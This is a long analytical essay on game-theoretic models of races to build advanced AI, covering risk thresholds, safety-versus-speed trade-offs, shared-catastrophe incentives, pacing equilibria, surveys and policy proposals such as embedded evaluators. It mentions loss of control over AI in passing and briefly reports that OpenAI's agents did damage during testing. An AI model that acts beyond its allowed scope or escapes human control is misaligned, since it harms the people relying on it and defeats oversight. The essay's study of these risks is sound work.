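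Modelers still have to choose a figure. Roussel and colleagues use 15 percent, noting that between 38 and 51 percent of researchers, depending on the question, see at least a 10 percent chance of disaster. They also cite an older survey that found a 31 percent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. None of the surveys they cite found a 15 percent chance. The figure is a reasonable compromise, but readers should not treat the results as if the data had determined it.

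The next table shows how the size of the prize changes the two thresholds from the previous section, one for racing against a rival that pauses (temptation) and one for racing against a rival that races (keep-up).

| Value of surviving (Y) | Value of the prize (Z) | Temptation threshold | Keep-up threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 10% | 11% |
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 33% |
| 1 | 4 | 40% | 67% |
| 0 | Any | 50% | 100% |

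In the last row, surviving is worth nothing without at least a share of the prize, so losing to a rival is as bad as death. A side will then race if its rival races, at any risk of doom below 100 percent. The keep-up threshold also rises to 100 percent in the milder case from the previous section, where only defeat is worthless and a shared pause keeps its full value.

The same calculation also gives the smallest prize that makes breaking a joint pause worthwhile at a given risk p. With Y = 1, that prize is 2p/(1 − 2p). At a risk of 5 percent, racing alone is worthwhile if the prize is worth more than a ninth as much as survival. Most of the estimates above therefore put the rivals in a prisoner's dilemma unless the prize is fairly small. Self-interest alone would sustain a pause only if the risk were much higher than most experts estimate or the prize were much smaller than the racers expect.

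### The case that winning is worth a great deal

The best-known argument for racing comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that democracies must therefore reach it first. Amodei shares much of this view, though he now wants to slow down where democracies can do so safely. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he imagines a data centre that holds the equivalent of 100 million geniuses. A government could assign 10 million each to military strategy, drone production, weapons research and so on. He thinks a country three years behind could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

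The advantage might also last. AI that improves AI could widen the leader's margin, and Amodei fears that an authoritarian state could use AI to make its repression permanent. If so, the losers would have no chance to recover, and the value of surviving a rival's victory would be closer to zero, as in the last row of the table.

Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips among its members, denies them to adversaries, and coordinates on safety, rather than simply build as fast as possible. In the payoff table, a side can win the prize only by accepting more risk. Export controls offer another way to win, because they hold a rival back without the leader taking more risk. But Roussel and colleagues find in their model that a rival that has fallen behind has less reason to pause. They also mention that soon after the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, the head of the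 Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to build it, with over $53 billion in investment.

### How decisive would victory be?

In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum challenge the assumption that the leader would gain a decisive advantage. That is a lot to assume. The rivals Amodei compares to swordsmen would lose only if the leader could turn research into weapons before they caught up, and factories and armies change more slowly than software. The losers would probably also benefit from some of the new medicines and economic growth.

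Such spillovers have a large effect on the game. Suppose a quarter of a prize worth 4 goes to the loser. The winner of a safe race then gets 4 in total and the loser gets 2, instead of 5 and 1. The temptation threshold falls from 40 to 25 percent and the keep-up threshold from 67 to 33 percent. These are the same thresholds as for a prize worth only as much as survival. The incentive to race comes from the gap between winning and losing, however valuable AI may be to everyone. A credible promise to share the benefits could therefore weaken that incentive even if nobody changed their mind about the danger.

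In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that winning would be decisive, but they argue that whatever makes it decisive also makes racing dangerous. In the payoff table, this means p and Z rise together, so raising the prize from 1 to 4 while leaving the risk at 10 percent would be a mistake. If the risk also rose to 45 percent, the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt.

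This seems right about the direction of the effect, but it doesn't establish the size. With Z at 4, the game changes only if the risk from each racer exceeds 40 percent, which is higher than nearly all the estimates above. Most of the surveys leave out the other dangers on Katzke and Futerman's list, war between great powers and a coup at home, so including them could close some of the gap.

A democracy that races to keep authoritarians from winning should allow for the chance that it will no longer be a democracy when it wins. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert in the 2026 panel sees about a 25 percent chance that, if AI advances rapidly, at least two of the eight largest democratic economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. Amodei himself worries about this and warns that governments or companies could use AI to seize power suddenly.

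The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, thinks the race has no prize. He calls it a suicide race because nobody has a convincing plan for controlling the AI that the winner would build. He wants the United States and China to develop powerful but controllable tools instead, and to leave the nuclear balance between them as it is. If p is close to 1, he is right that it hardly matters who wins.

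Some critics object that permanent authoritarianism may be a bigger danger than loss of control. But a dictator can use AI to rule forever only if the AI obeys, so the size of that danger depends on how likely people are to keep control. Suppose the chance of lasting authoritarian rule is 50 percent if they do. The overall chance of that outcome is then 45 percent for someone who thinks control is 90 percent likely, but 10 percent for someone who thinks it is 20 percent likely. Two people can therefore disagree about racing even if they agree about how likely dictatorship is when AI can be controlled. Tegmark replies that even a person who fears dictatorship far more than extinction shouldn't build something nobody can control.

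The other objection is that someone could use a controllable tool to design an uncontrollable one. Tegmark concedes that safety standards would have to forbid completely unrestricted assistants. His alternative therefore also needs enforcement, and its success depends on whether regulators can tell safe tools from dangerous ones.

### When danger is a reason to race

The expected value of winning falls as the risk rises, though even a high risk may not end the argument. With Y = 1 and Z = 4, racing alone is worth 4.5 at a risk of 10 percent but only 1.5 at 70 percent, because the winner is less likely to survive to enjoy the same prize.

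By contrast, the more dangerous AI looks, the more a side should be willing to give up to keep its rival from racing. If the rival breaks a joint pause, the payoff of the side left behind drops from 3 to 1 − p, where p is the risk. That is a loss of 2.1 at a risk of 10 percent, 2.5 at 50 percent, and 2.7 at 70 percent.

That could lead it to seek a treaty, to sabotage the rival's project, or to try to win the race and then shut that project down. The payoff table leaves out the last possibility, because in the table a side that joins the race only adds its own risk to its rival's.

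If a side is sure it can win and then stop its rival before the rival does any harm, racing lets it replace the rival's risk with its own. Suppose both sides are equally dangerous. At 70 percent risk, racing gives it 1.5 and standing aside gives it 0.3. Racing is five times as good at every level of risk below 100 percent, so there is no longer a keep-up threshold. A side that also thinks it is more careful than its rival has an even stronger reason to race. Both sides can believe they are the more careful one, but at least one of them must be wrong.

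### What governments and publics believe

All of this depends on the risk leaders perceive, which may be far from any expert's estimate. President Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). A leader who puts the risk near zero will want to race in every row of the threshold table.

His government does take other dangers from AI seriously. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on June 12, 2026, the government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models. The suspension is consistent with worry about what foreigners might do with the models, but it is little evidence of whether the government fears losing control of the models themselves.

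The evidence on China is thinner. China was among the 28 countries that signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which raised concerns about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. But signing a declaration commits a country to little. Tegmark thinks China's leaders may be more worried about extinction than Western leaders are, though one of his critics finds the evidence for this weak. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows how likely they think a catastrophe is.

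A Politico poll of 2,064 American adults in mid-September 2026, reported by the Express Tribune, found that 17 percent thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Forty-eight percent wanted to pause development, while 31 percent wanted to continue. About half believed that AI leaders who issue such warnings are sincere, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing.

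These answers are hard to turn into a value for p. People who call the risk of human extinction "moderate" may have a very small probability in mind, or no number at all. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked for a number, members of the public gave only a 35 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Experts gave 62 percent.

The polls that Roussel and colleagues cite as a sign of growing concern don't clearly show growth since 2023. That year, 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatened humanity, and in 2026, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk. About 60 percent supported a six-month pause in 2023, and 48 percent chose a pause in 2026, when the poll also offered continued development as an option. Because the questions differed, the lower figure doesn't show that support has fallen either.

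Specialists' opinions may matter more to a government that relies on their advice. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. Voters can affect the race without persuading a president that AI is dangerous, if racing would lose votes at the next election. In the September poll, 44 percent of Trump's voters favoured a pause.

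## Why can a race go on when the racers expect it may end in disaster?

Economists and AI researchers have built several models of why racers who take the danger of advanced AI seriously might keep going, even though a catastrophe would hit the winner too. In some, competition pushes the racers to take risks that they would all rather avoid. In others, the danger is the same whatever any one racer does, so it gives nobody a reason to stop.

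### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Only the winner's safety level then affects the outcome. If it is 0.7, the AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

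A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All n teams choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, so it gains εse/µ. But the cut also makes its AI less likely to work, and because the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, this lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The equilibrium is where the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). If this is above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

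With five teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, each team sets its safety at 0.4, and the race ends in disaster 60 percent of the time. Each team's average payoff is 0.08. If all five took full precautions, each would still have a one-in-five chance of winning, and its average payoff would rise to 0.2. No team can bring about that outcome alone, because raising its own safety would make a less careful rival more likely to win.

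When teams know one another's capabilities, the precautions they take depend on the gap between the top two. The runner-up can overtake the leader only by cutting its safety level below the leader's by more than the leader's head start. If the head start is 0.3 and enmity is 1, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.3 without making it worthwhile for the runner-up to cut its own safety far enough to win. The leader therefore runs a 70 percent risk of disaster, and it would need a head start of 1 to be completely safe.

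With µ at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity between them, and more information about capabilities all raise the risk here. A team that knows only its own capability won't take big risks unless it is weak, and weak teams rarely win. When capabilities are public, even a strong leader takes big risks if the runner-up is close behind.

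These patterns have exceptions. If µ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent, because the best of five teams is rarely weak. Public information can also be safer than private information when µ and enmity are both low.

### What rivals know about each other

Parties to a pause need to know what the others are doing, which is a problem if information about rivals makes a race more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that such information increases the danger only in some races. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, using a measure, m, of how decisive a lead is. A lead of k multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(mk), where e here is the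 mathematical constant, about 2.718.

In the paper's main example, public information is more dangerous than private information only if m is above about 6. At that level, a state that leads by 0.1 has a 65 percent chance of winning, and one that leads by 0.5 has a 95 percent chance. Public information makes states compete less if they discover they are far apart, but makes them cut their precautions sharply if they discover they are close. When m is lower, luck matters more and a state gains less by cutting precautions, so the reduction in competition outweighs the loss of precautions. Having no information, even about one's own capability, is always at least as safe as having private information.

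People who believe that a tiny lead in AI would be decisive therefore have the most reason to worry about openness. For everyone else, the model gives some mild reason for optimism about monitoring.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which either side's carelessness can cause a disaster, as in the payoff table. Suppose both sides' precautions count equally, enmity is complete, and neither side knows its own capability or its rival's. Each side then takes half the precautions it would take if only the winner's counted, because cutting safety improves its chance of winning by the same amount but reduces the safety of the outcome by only half as much.

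Two historical cases illustrate how beliefs about a rival can drive a race. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds by 1959, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 it knew it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, but it went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race.

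The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the first atomic bomb, is a closer example of a race that its participants feared. The physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Calculations showed this was improbable, but Teller and some colleagues remained uneasy until after the first test. The government pressed on partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it, so they don't show how often its predictions hold.

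### Ruin that falls on everyone

In the models discussed so far, the racers create the danger by cutting their own precautions. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025; revised in May 2026 as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*) explains how even a far greater danger could fail to restrain them. The paper describes two states close to deploying AGI. The first to deploy takes most or all of the prize. If its AI turns out to be misaligned, both states suffer the same ruin, whichever state deployed it.

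Suppose that leading is worth 10, following is worth 2, and either way there is a 30 percent chance of a ruin in which each state loses 100. The expected loss from ruin is 30, so leading gives −20 and following gives −28. A state should therefore lead, although it expects to lose by doing so. If each state lost 1,000 in a ruin, the payoffs would be −290 and −298, and leading would still be better by 8. The size of the loss doesn't affect the choice because the expected loss is the same whether a state leads or follows. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

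Nuclear deterrence is different because a state that decides against a first strike normally keeps the peace, so holding back gives it 0 instead of −28. A payoff of −20 for striking is then a good reason not to strike, and the reason gets stronger the more harm a war would do.

Tan uses the cancellation effect to define a "suicide region", the range of prizes for which states race even though they expect to lose by it. For example, suppose the AI has a 70 percent chance of being safe, deploying it costs 5, ruin means a loss of 100, and the follower gets none of the prize. A state would rather lead than follow if the prize is above about 7, but it expects to gain from leading only if the prize is above 50, so the suicide region runs from about 7 to 50. If ruin meant a loss of 1,000, the region would run from about 7 to 436. In this model, a worse disaster doesn't deter states from racing,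 but it widens the range of prizes for which they race at an expected loss.

This argument assumes that waiting does not lower the risk. Suppose a state could cut the chance of ruin from 30 to 20 percent by standing aside. Following would be worth 2 − 20, or −18, which beats the −20 from leading. Any cut of more than 8 percentage points would make following the better choice. If the loss from ruin were 1,000, a cut of more than 0.8 points would be enough. So if waiting lowers the risk even slightly, a bad enough disaster would deter a state from racing.

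Tan assumes that AI gets safer with more research time, but the states in the model never compare deploying now with both deploying later. If one state waits, its rival immediately deploys an equally dangerous system. This assumption may be realistic in the last days of a race, or for a small company whose choices hardly affect the total risk. It is much less realistic for two leaders with years to go. The next section discusses papers that model races in which waiting lets safety catch up, including Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026).

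This difference also explains why Tan is more pessimistic than Abraham and colleagues at RAND. In their model, two countries avoid the extra danger if both hold back. Tan argues that the model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas a state already in a race has to assume its rival will accelerate.

### Would a warning, a fine or a shared prize stop it?

Tan doubts that a "warning shot", a serious accident short of extinction, would persuade the racers to stop, though many people expect it would. An accident would make ruin look worse, but how bad ruin looks cancels out when the racers decide whether to continue.

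However, an accident would probably also make AI look more likely to fail, and that effect does not cancel out, because a leader collects the prize only if its AI works. In the last example, halving the chance of success to 35 percent would double the smallest prize worth racing for, from about 7 to 14. That would stop a race for a prize of 10 but not a race for a prize of 1,000. Tan is therefore right about warning shots if the prize is enormous and waiting is useless. But an accident could also persuade the racers that waiting would help, a possibility the model excludes.

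A warning shot could even speed up the race. If a state thinks its own AI is less likely than its rival's to cause ruin, it sees an extra benefit in leading, equal to the difference in probability multiplied by the loss from ruin. With a loss of 100 and a difference of 10 percentage points, this benefit is 10, more than the 8 that the state gains by leading in the toy case. Tan calls this benefit the saviour premium, and it grows as ruin looks worse.

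Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. One is to make whoever deploys unsafe AI liable for a sum that its rival doesn't have to pay. In the toy case, a liability of 27 would stop the leader, because a 30 percent chance of paying it is an expected cost of 8.1. The liability must be twice the cost of ruin to rule out every deployment that leaves the two states worse off in total, because each state bears that cost. The formula in Tan's first version required no liability when the follower gets nothing, which is when the race is fiercest. Tan corrects this in the revision and concedes that no company or state could post twice the cost of global ruin.

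Nobody could collect the money after an extinction. Tan therefore wants developers to deposit it beforehand and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm follows. The formula, however, charges the leader only if the AI fails. The deposit could be smaller than Tan's figure, because a guaranteed loss of 60 deters as much as a 30 percent chance of losing 200. This would be a licensing system backed by a very large fine, and it would depend on the certificates being reliable. A government could impose it on companies, but no authority could impose it on the United States or China.

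The other proposal is to share the prize. If leader and follower each got 6 in the toy case, both would expect −24, and neither would have a reason to go first. In the example with a 70 percent chance of success, the follower would need 46 percent of the prize for the race to match the states' joint interest. Tan suggests a treaty under which the winner hands over part of its gains. But the model assumes that the winner will dominate the loser completely, so nothing could make the winner honor the treaty. Prize-sharing is more plausible between companies under one government, or between states whose rivalry is less one-sided than Tan assumes.

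### Racing even when delay makes AI safer

A race can also continue when waiting does lower the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during a takeoff, the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so in the main case a slower takeoff is safer. A catastrophic failure or loss of control over AI wipes out what all three labs stand to gain.

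Gan asks how much hazard one more month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. If all three labs slowed together, the month would have to lower the cumulative hazard (the monthly hazards added up) by only 0.25 percentage points, to make up for getting the rewards later. A lab that decides for itself demands 8.3 points, made up as follows:

- **Discounting, 0.25:** the lab would rather have its rewards sooner.
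- **Harm to others, 0.50:** when one lab slows down, the total hazard falls by only a third as much as when all three do, but the lab still bears the full cost of its own delay.
- **The contest, 7.5:** a lab that slows down is less likely to win the commercial prize.

The results differ enormously depending on which of these incentives remain:

| What the labs respond to | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
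|---|---|---|---|
| All three incentives | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The contest and discounting, with each lab counting its own hazard in full | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| Harm to others and discounting, with no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule if it is done first, but only 39 percent if the harm to others has already been removed. The order matters because the two incentives multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the hazard needs only a third as much temptation to race. The contest's average share over both orders is 65 percent, or 44 percent if the race carries a 25 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 75 percent.

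Gan assumes that racing labs use half their computing power for capability research, and then makes the contest strong enough to explain that share, so these figures do not measure how strongly the contest motivates real labs. The 7.5 points are what remains after the other incentives are counted. If the contest were half as sensitive to arrival times, the racing labs would use only 8 percent of their computing power for capability research, and the risk would fall to 49 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and 75 percent is far above most of the estimates in the previous section.

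The common rule is also extreme, almost stopping capability research for nearly six years. It is best only for the labs, since the model leaves out what customers lose by waiting. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff by at most a year, the risk would be 47 percent. The more reliable result is qualitative: labs can race towards a danger they all recognise, even though delay would reduce it, because each lab would bear the losses from its own delay but share the benefit with the others.

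Gan applies this to the safety audits in September's White House accord. In the model, forcing every lab to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent lowers the risk from 75 to 54 percent. The labs undo part of the benefit by putting all their remaining computing power into capability. Publishing every capability discovery immediately would slow them to the pace of the common rule, because no lab could get ahead. But foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, would also get the discoveries.

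### How the number of companies matters

In Gan's main case, the risk is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four or five. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a more fragmented industry is more dangerous. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed, because each firm has more rivals to beat.

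Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists behind the model, told UChicago Harris (2026), a public policy school, that firms may keep racing even after AGI has become a losing bet for them. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm might as well race and hope to win. Her argument is close to Tan's but applies more naturally to an industry with many firms, where one firm's withdrawal changes the risk very little.

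Extra resources always bring AGI sooner in this model, but they can make it safer or more dangerous depending on the number of firms. With few firms, each can put some of the extra resources into safety. A cap on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with only a few leading firms, although many proposals for slowing AI depend on such caps.

The two models give different results when one company slows down alone. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that convincingly commits to slowing down should lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's main case, a small slowdown by one of the three labs doesn't change the others' speed, and a large one makes them slow down only part of the way. If the prize were smaller relative to each company's value without it, rivals would speed up in response to a small slowdown. On Gan's figures, a short delay like Anthropic's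 is therefore unlikely to slow its rivals much unless they expect it to lead to a common rule.

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita also concludes from the model that firms may want regulation because common rules relieve the pressure to cut corners. This offers an answer to David Sacks's suspicion about the companies' motives, since a company can gain from a rule that applies equally to all of them.

### How people behave in a race

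The models assume that racers calculate. An experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han gives some evidence on what people do. Players recruited online raced in pairs, choosing between safe development and faster, unsafe development. The winner of each race got 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. A winner who suffered a setback lost everything earned in the race.

Players chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk of a setback was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. This drop was fairly small, at about a third of a standard deviation. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group later, and far more of its members came from South Africa, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

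The rules may explain part of this indifference to risk. A player ran the maximum risk only by choosing the unsafe option in every round. In a nine-round race between two otherwise safe players, a single unsafe choice turned a tie into a win, doubling the prize from 50 to 100. Even in the group whose maximum risk was 90 percent, that choice carried only a 10 percent risk of a setback. Some unsafe choices therefore made sense at every level of risk, so the experiment is only weak evidence that people ignore danger when they compete.

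The evidence that players copy each other is somewhat better. Among players who had just chosen safely, the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if their opponent had just chosen unsafely. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others from the start. In an analysis that allowed for this, the ratio fell to 1.3 and was no longer statistically significant.

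The effect in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker still. When both players had just chosen safely, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third in one analysis (p = 0.048) and by about a quarter in the other, where the effect was not significant. But among players who had just chosen unsafely, the estimates suggest that those who were ahead were slightly more likely to do so again.

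## When would rivals hold back out of self-interest?

Demis Hassabis said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he would probably advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take these remarks to suggest that each company would prefer to slow down, but only if its rivals did too. Their second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, works out when two such companies would slow down without a government or contract forcing them to.

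### A race against a safety threshold

In the second paper's model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from zero (pausing) to one (racing at full speed), and each sees what the other has built. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g, between zero and one. There is no danger while the leading firm is at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk may increase with the leader's distance above the threshold. The disaster could be extinction, but it could also be an accident that killed nobody and led to a permanent ban on AI.

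The hazard here is a state hazard, meaning that a firm's models are dangerous for as long as they are above the threshold. If the firm pauses when they are already above it, they stay dangerous until safety catches up. A firm that paces itself moves along the threshold at speed g, which carries no risk.

A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate a, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate b, which is smaller than a. Each firm's profits therefore grow at rate a − b when both race and at g(a − b) when both pace. Because the hazard can change during a race, Fudenberg and Koh summarise it by the effective hazard, h. This is the constant hazard that would make a joint race from the threshold worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual, changing hazard.

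The result depends on where h lies:

- If h is below (1 − g)(a − b), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
- If h is between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If h is above (1 − g)a, pacing is an equilibrium and racing by all is not.

Both cutoffs come from the cost of slowing down. A firm that slows from full speed to g gives up profit growth of (1 − g)a. If its rival slows too, it gets (1 − g)b of that back, so a joint slowdown costs it only (1 − g)(a − b). The firms prefer slowing down together to racing if the hazard they avoid is larger than this net cost. Above the higher cutoff, a firm with a lead would slow down for a while even if its rival never did.

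With a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. With g = 0.9 they are 0.1 and 0.2. These are rates per unit of time, and the model leaves the unit open. If the unit is a decade, the profits of two racing firms grow by about 10 percent a year, and the cutoffs are as follows:

| Safety speed (g) | Only racing holds | Either can hold | Pacing holds, racing by all does not |
|---|---|---|---|
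| 0.5 | Hazard below 5% a year | 5–10% a year | Above 10% a year |
| 0.9 | Hazard below 1% a year | 1–2% a year | Above 2% a year |

The estimate by Anthropic's head of alignment science, spread evenly over the decade, is about 1 percent a year. At that level of risk, the firms would race if safety advances at half speed, and would be on the boundary if it advances at nine-tenths speed. But the cutoffs rise with profit growth, so a boom in AI profits would make restraint much harder to sustain. If racing doubled both firms' profits every year, the lower cutoff at half speed would correspond to a 29 percent chance of disaster each year.

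This result is in one way more hopeful than the payoff table's prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides prefer a joint pause but cannot keep it. As long as each firm sees the other's moves at once, joint pacing from the threshold can hold whenever both firms prefer it to a joint race. A firm gains nothing by breaking away, because its rival responds before it can collect a prize. With g at 0.5, a discount rate of 30 percent a year and an effective hazard of 9 percent a year, pacing is worth 4 years of current profits to each firm and racing about 3.4.

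### Who slows down first?

Even in the middle range, a firm can't bring about joint pacing just by slowing down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives the example of a leader that is level with the safety threshold and, on the decade scale, a year ahead of its rival. If the leader paces, the rival catches up in two years. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety. Its payoff is worth 3.40 years of current profits, slightly less than the 3.45 it would get by racing from the start.

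But if the rival also holds back once it has caught up, the same slowdown is worth 3.70. The possible gain is so much larger than the possible loss that the leader should slow down if it thinks the chance of the rival holding back is above about 17 percent. Even a short delay like Anthropic's gives rivals a chance to show how they would respond.

### Fast safety research, patience and an early start

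Faster safety progress weakens firms' incentive to pace by making racing less dangerous, because they pull away from the threshold more slowly. But it also strengthens that incentive by reducing the growth they lose by pacing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the second effect is at least as strong as the first if each further step above the threshold adds no more hazard than the one before.

Suppose the hazard rises in proportion to the distance, and steeply enough that the effective hazard is 9 percent a year when g is 0.5. If g rises to 0.9, the effective hazard drops to about 2.6 percent, but the upper cutoff drops from 10 to 2 percent. The effective hazard is then above the cutoff, so racing by all is no longer an equilibrium. Fast safety research doesn't guarantee this outcome, because if the hazard rises slowly enough with distance, racing by all remains an equilibrium however close g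 gets to one.

Patience also favours pacing when the hazard grows during a race, because the worst danger comes late and an impatient firm gives it little weight. In the example with g at 0.5, raising the discount rate from 30 to 70 percent a year would lower the effective hazard from 9 to 4.7 percent, just below the lower cutoff, so pacing would collapse. If the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, patience does not affect the cutoffs.

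The firms also have to start in time. When safety is far behind, a pause is a long wait during which profits stand still and existing models remain dangerous. With a constant hazard of 9 percent a year, g at 0.5 and a discount rate of 30 percent, two tied firms prefer pausing to racing only if safety can catch up within about 15 months. Racing for 15 months beyond the threshold leaves safety that far behind. After that they keep racing, although both would have preferred to pace from the beginning.

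A slowdown can also come too early. Under the pacing strategy, both firms race until they reach the threshold, since there is no risk to avoid below it. That fits Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. The case for pacing now therefore depends on where the threshold is, and the model assumes that both firms can see it. Real companies disagree about where it is, and a company that believes its models are safe won't regard its own progress as a breach.

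### The threat of renewed racing

Once both firms are pacing, a grim trigger is one strategy that can keep either from speeding up again. Each firm paces as long as both always have, and both race forever once either stops pacing. The threat is credible when the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)a, because racing is then each firm's best response to a rival that races. A firm tempted to cheat keeps pacing if that is worth more to it than the race it would start.

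Grim triggers are dangerous if firms can misread each other. A false report of a secret training run would set off a permanent race that neither firm wanted, and the model doesn't include false reports. The same condition also supports a more forgiving strategy, in which a firm that has fallen behind races only until it catches up, and then both pace again. This would be much better for a real agreement, because one mistake wouldn't have to end it.

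If firms can respond to the whole history of the race and are patient enough, both can sometimes do even better than by pacing together if they take turns, with one developing while the other waits. Taking turns involves some risk of disaster, so the arrangement the firms like best may not be the safest.

### Models kept behind closed doors

AI companies finish and use models internally before they release them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this as a fixed lag between building a capability and revealing it. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead throughout the lag, before its rival reacts. Even if the rival races afterwards, it never catches up.

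How long a lag pacing can survive depends on the hazard. With g at 0.5, the same discount rate and a constant hazard, the formulas give these limits on the decade scale:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 6% | About 10 months |
| 7% | About 2 years |
| 9% | About 6 years |
| 10% or more | Any lag |

If everything happened ten times as fast, with the annual hazard and discount rate ten times as high, the 10 months would shrink to about one. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile, and when AI is advancing quickly.

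Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example through embedded evaluators. Amodei announced such an arrangement in September. According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's evaluators get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By November, Anthropic had begun working with the evaluators, according to Amodei. The right to publish matters because an evaluator who reports only to the company doesn't shorten the lag before rivals learn of its progress. States are harder and more expensive to monitor than companies.

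The model assumes that a hidden capability has no value and does no harm until it is released. But a company can use an unreleased AI system to speed up its own research, which makes a hidden lead more tempting. A system can also do damage during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July, which gives the company some reason for caution. It may be impossible to tell which effect is larger without knowing how much research the hidden systems do.

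Openness also makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two tied firms can still end up racing at any lag, because if only one slows down, the other will advance the frontier just as fast.

*Racing to Ruin* adds the problem of trust. In its model, a firm that stops can never restart, and development itself creates the danger, so the danger ends when both firms stop. If each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster is certain. The same happens, however quickly they can detect a stop, if each has too little trust that its rival is rational enough to stop.

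When trust is moderate, faster detection can even discourage firms from stopping. Each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first, so neither wants to go first. Stopping immediately becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is faster still. A modest improvement in monitoring might therefore achieve little unless the parties also agree to stop on the same date.

### Why danger deters here

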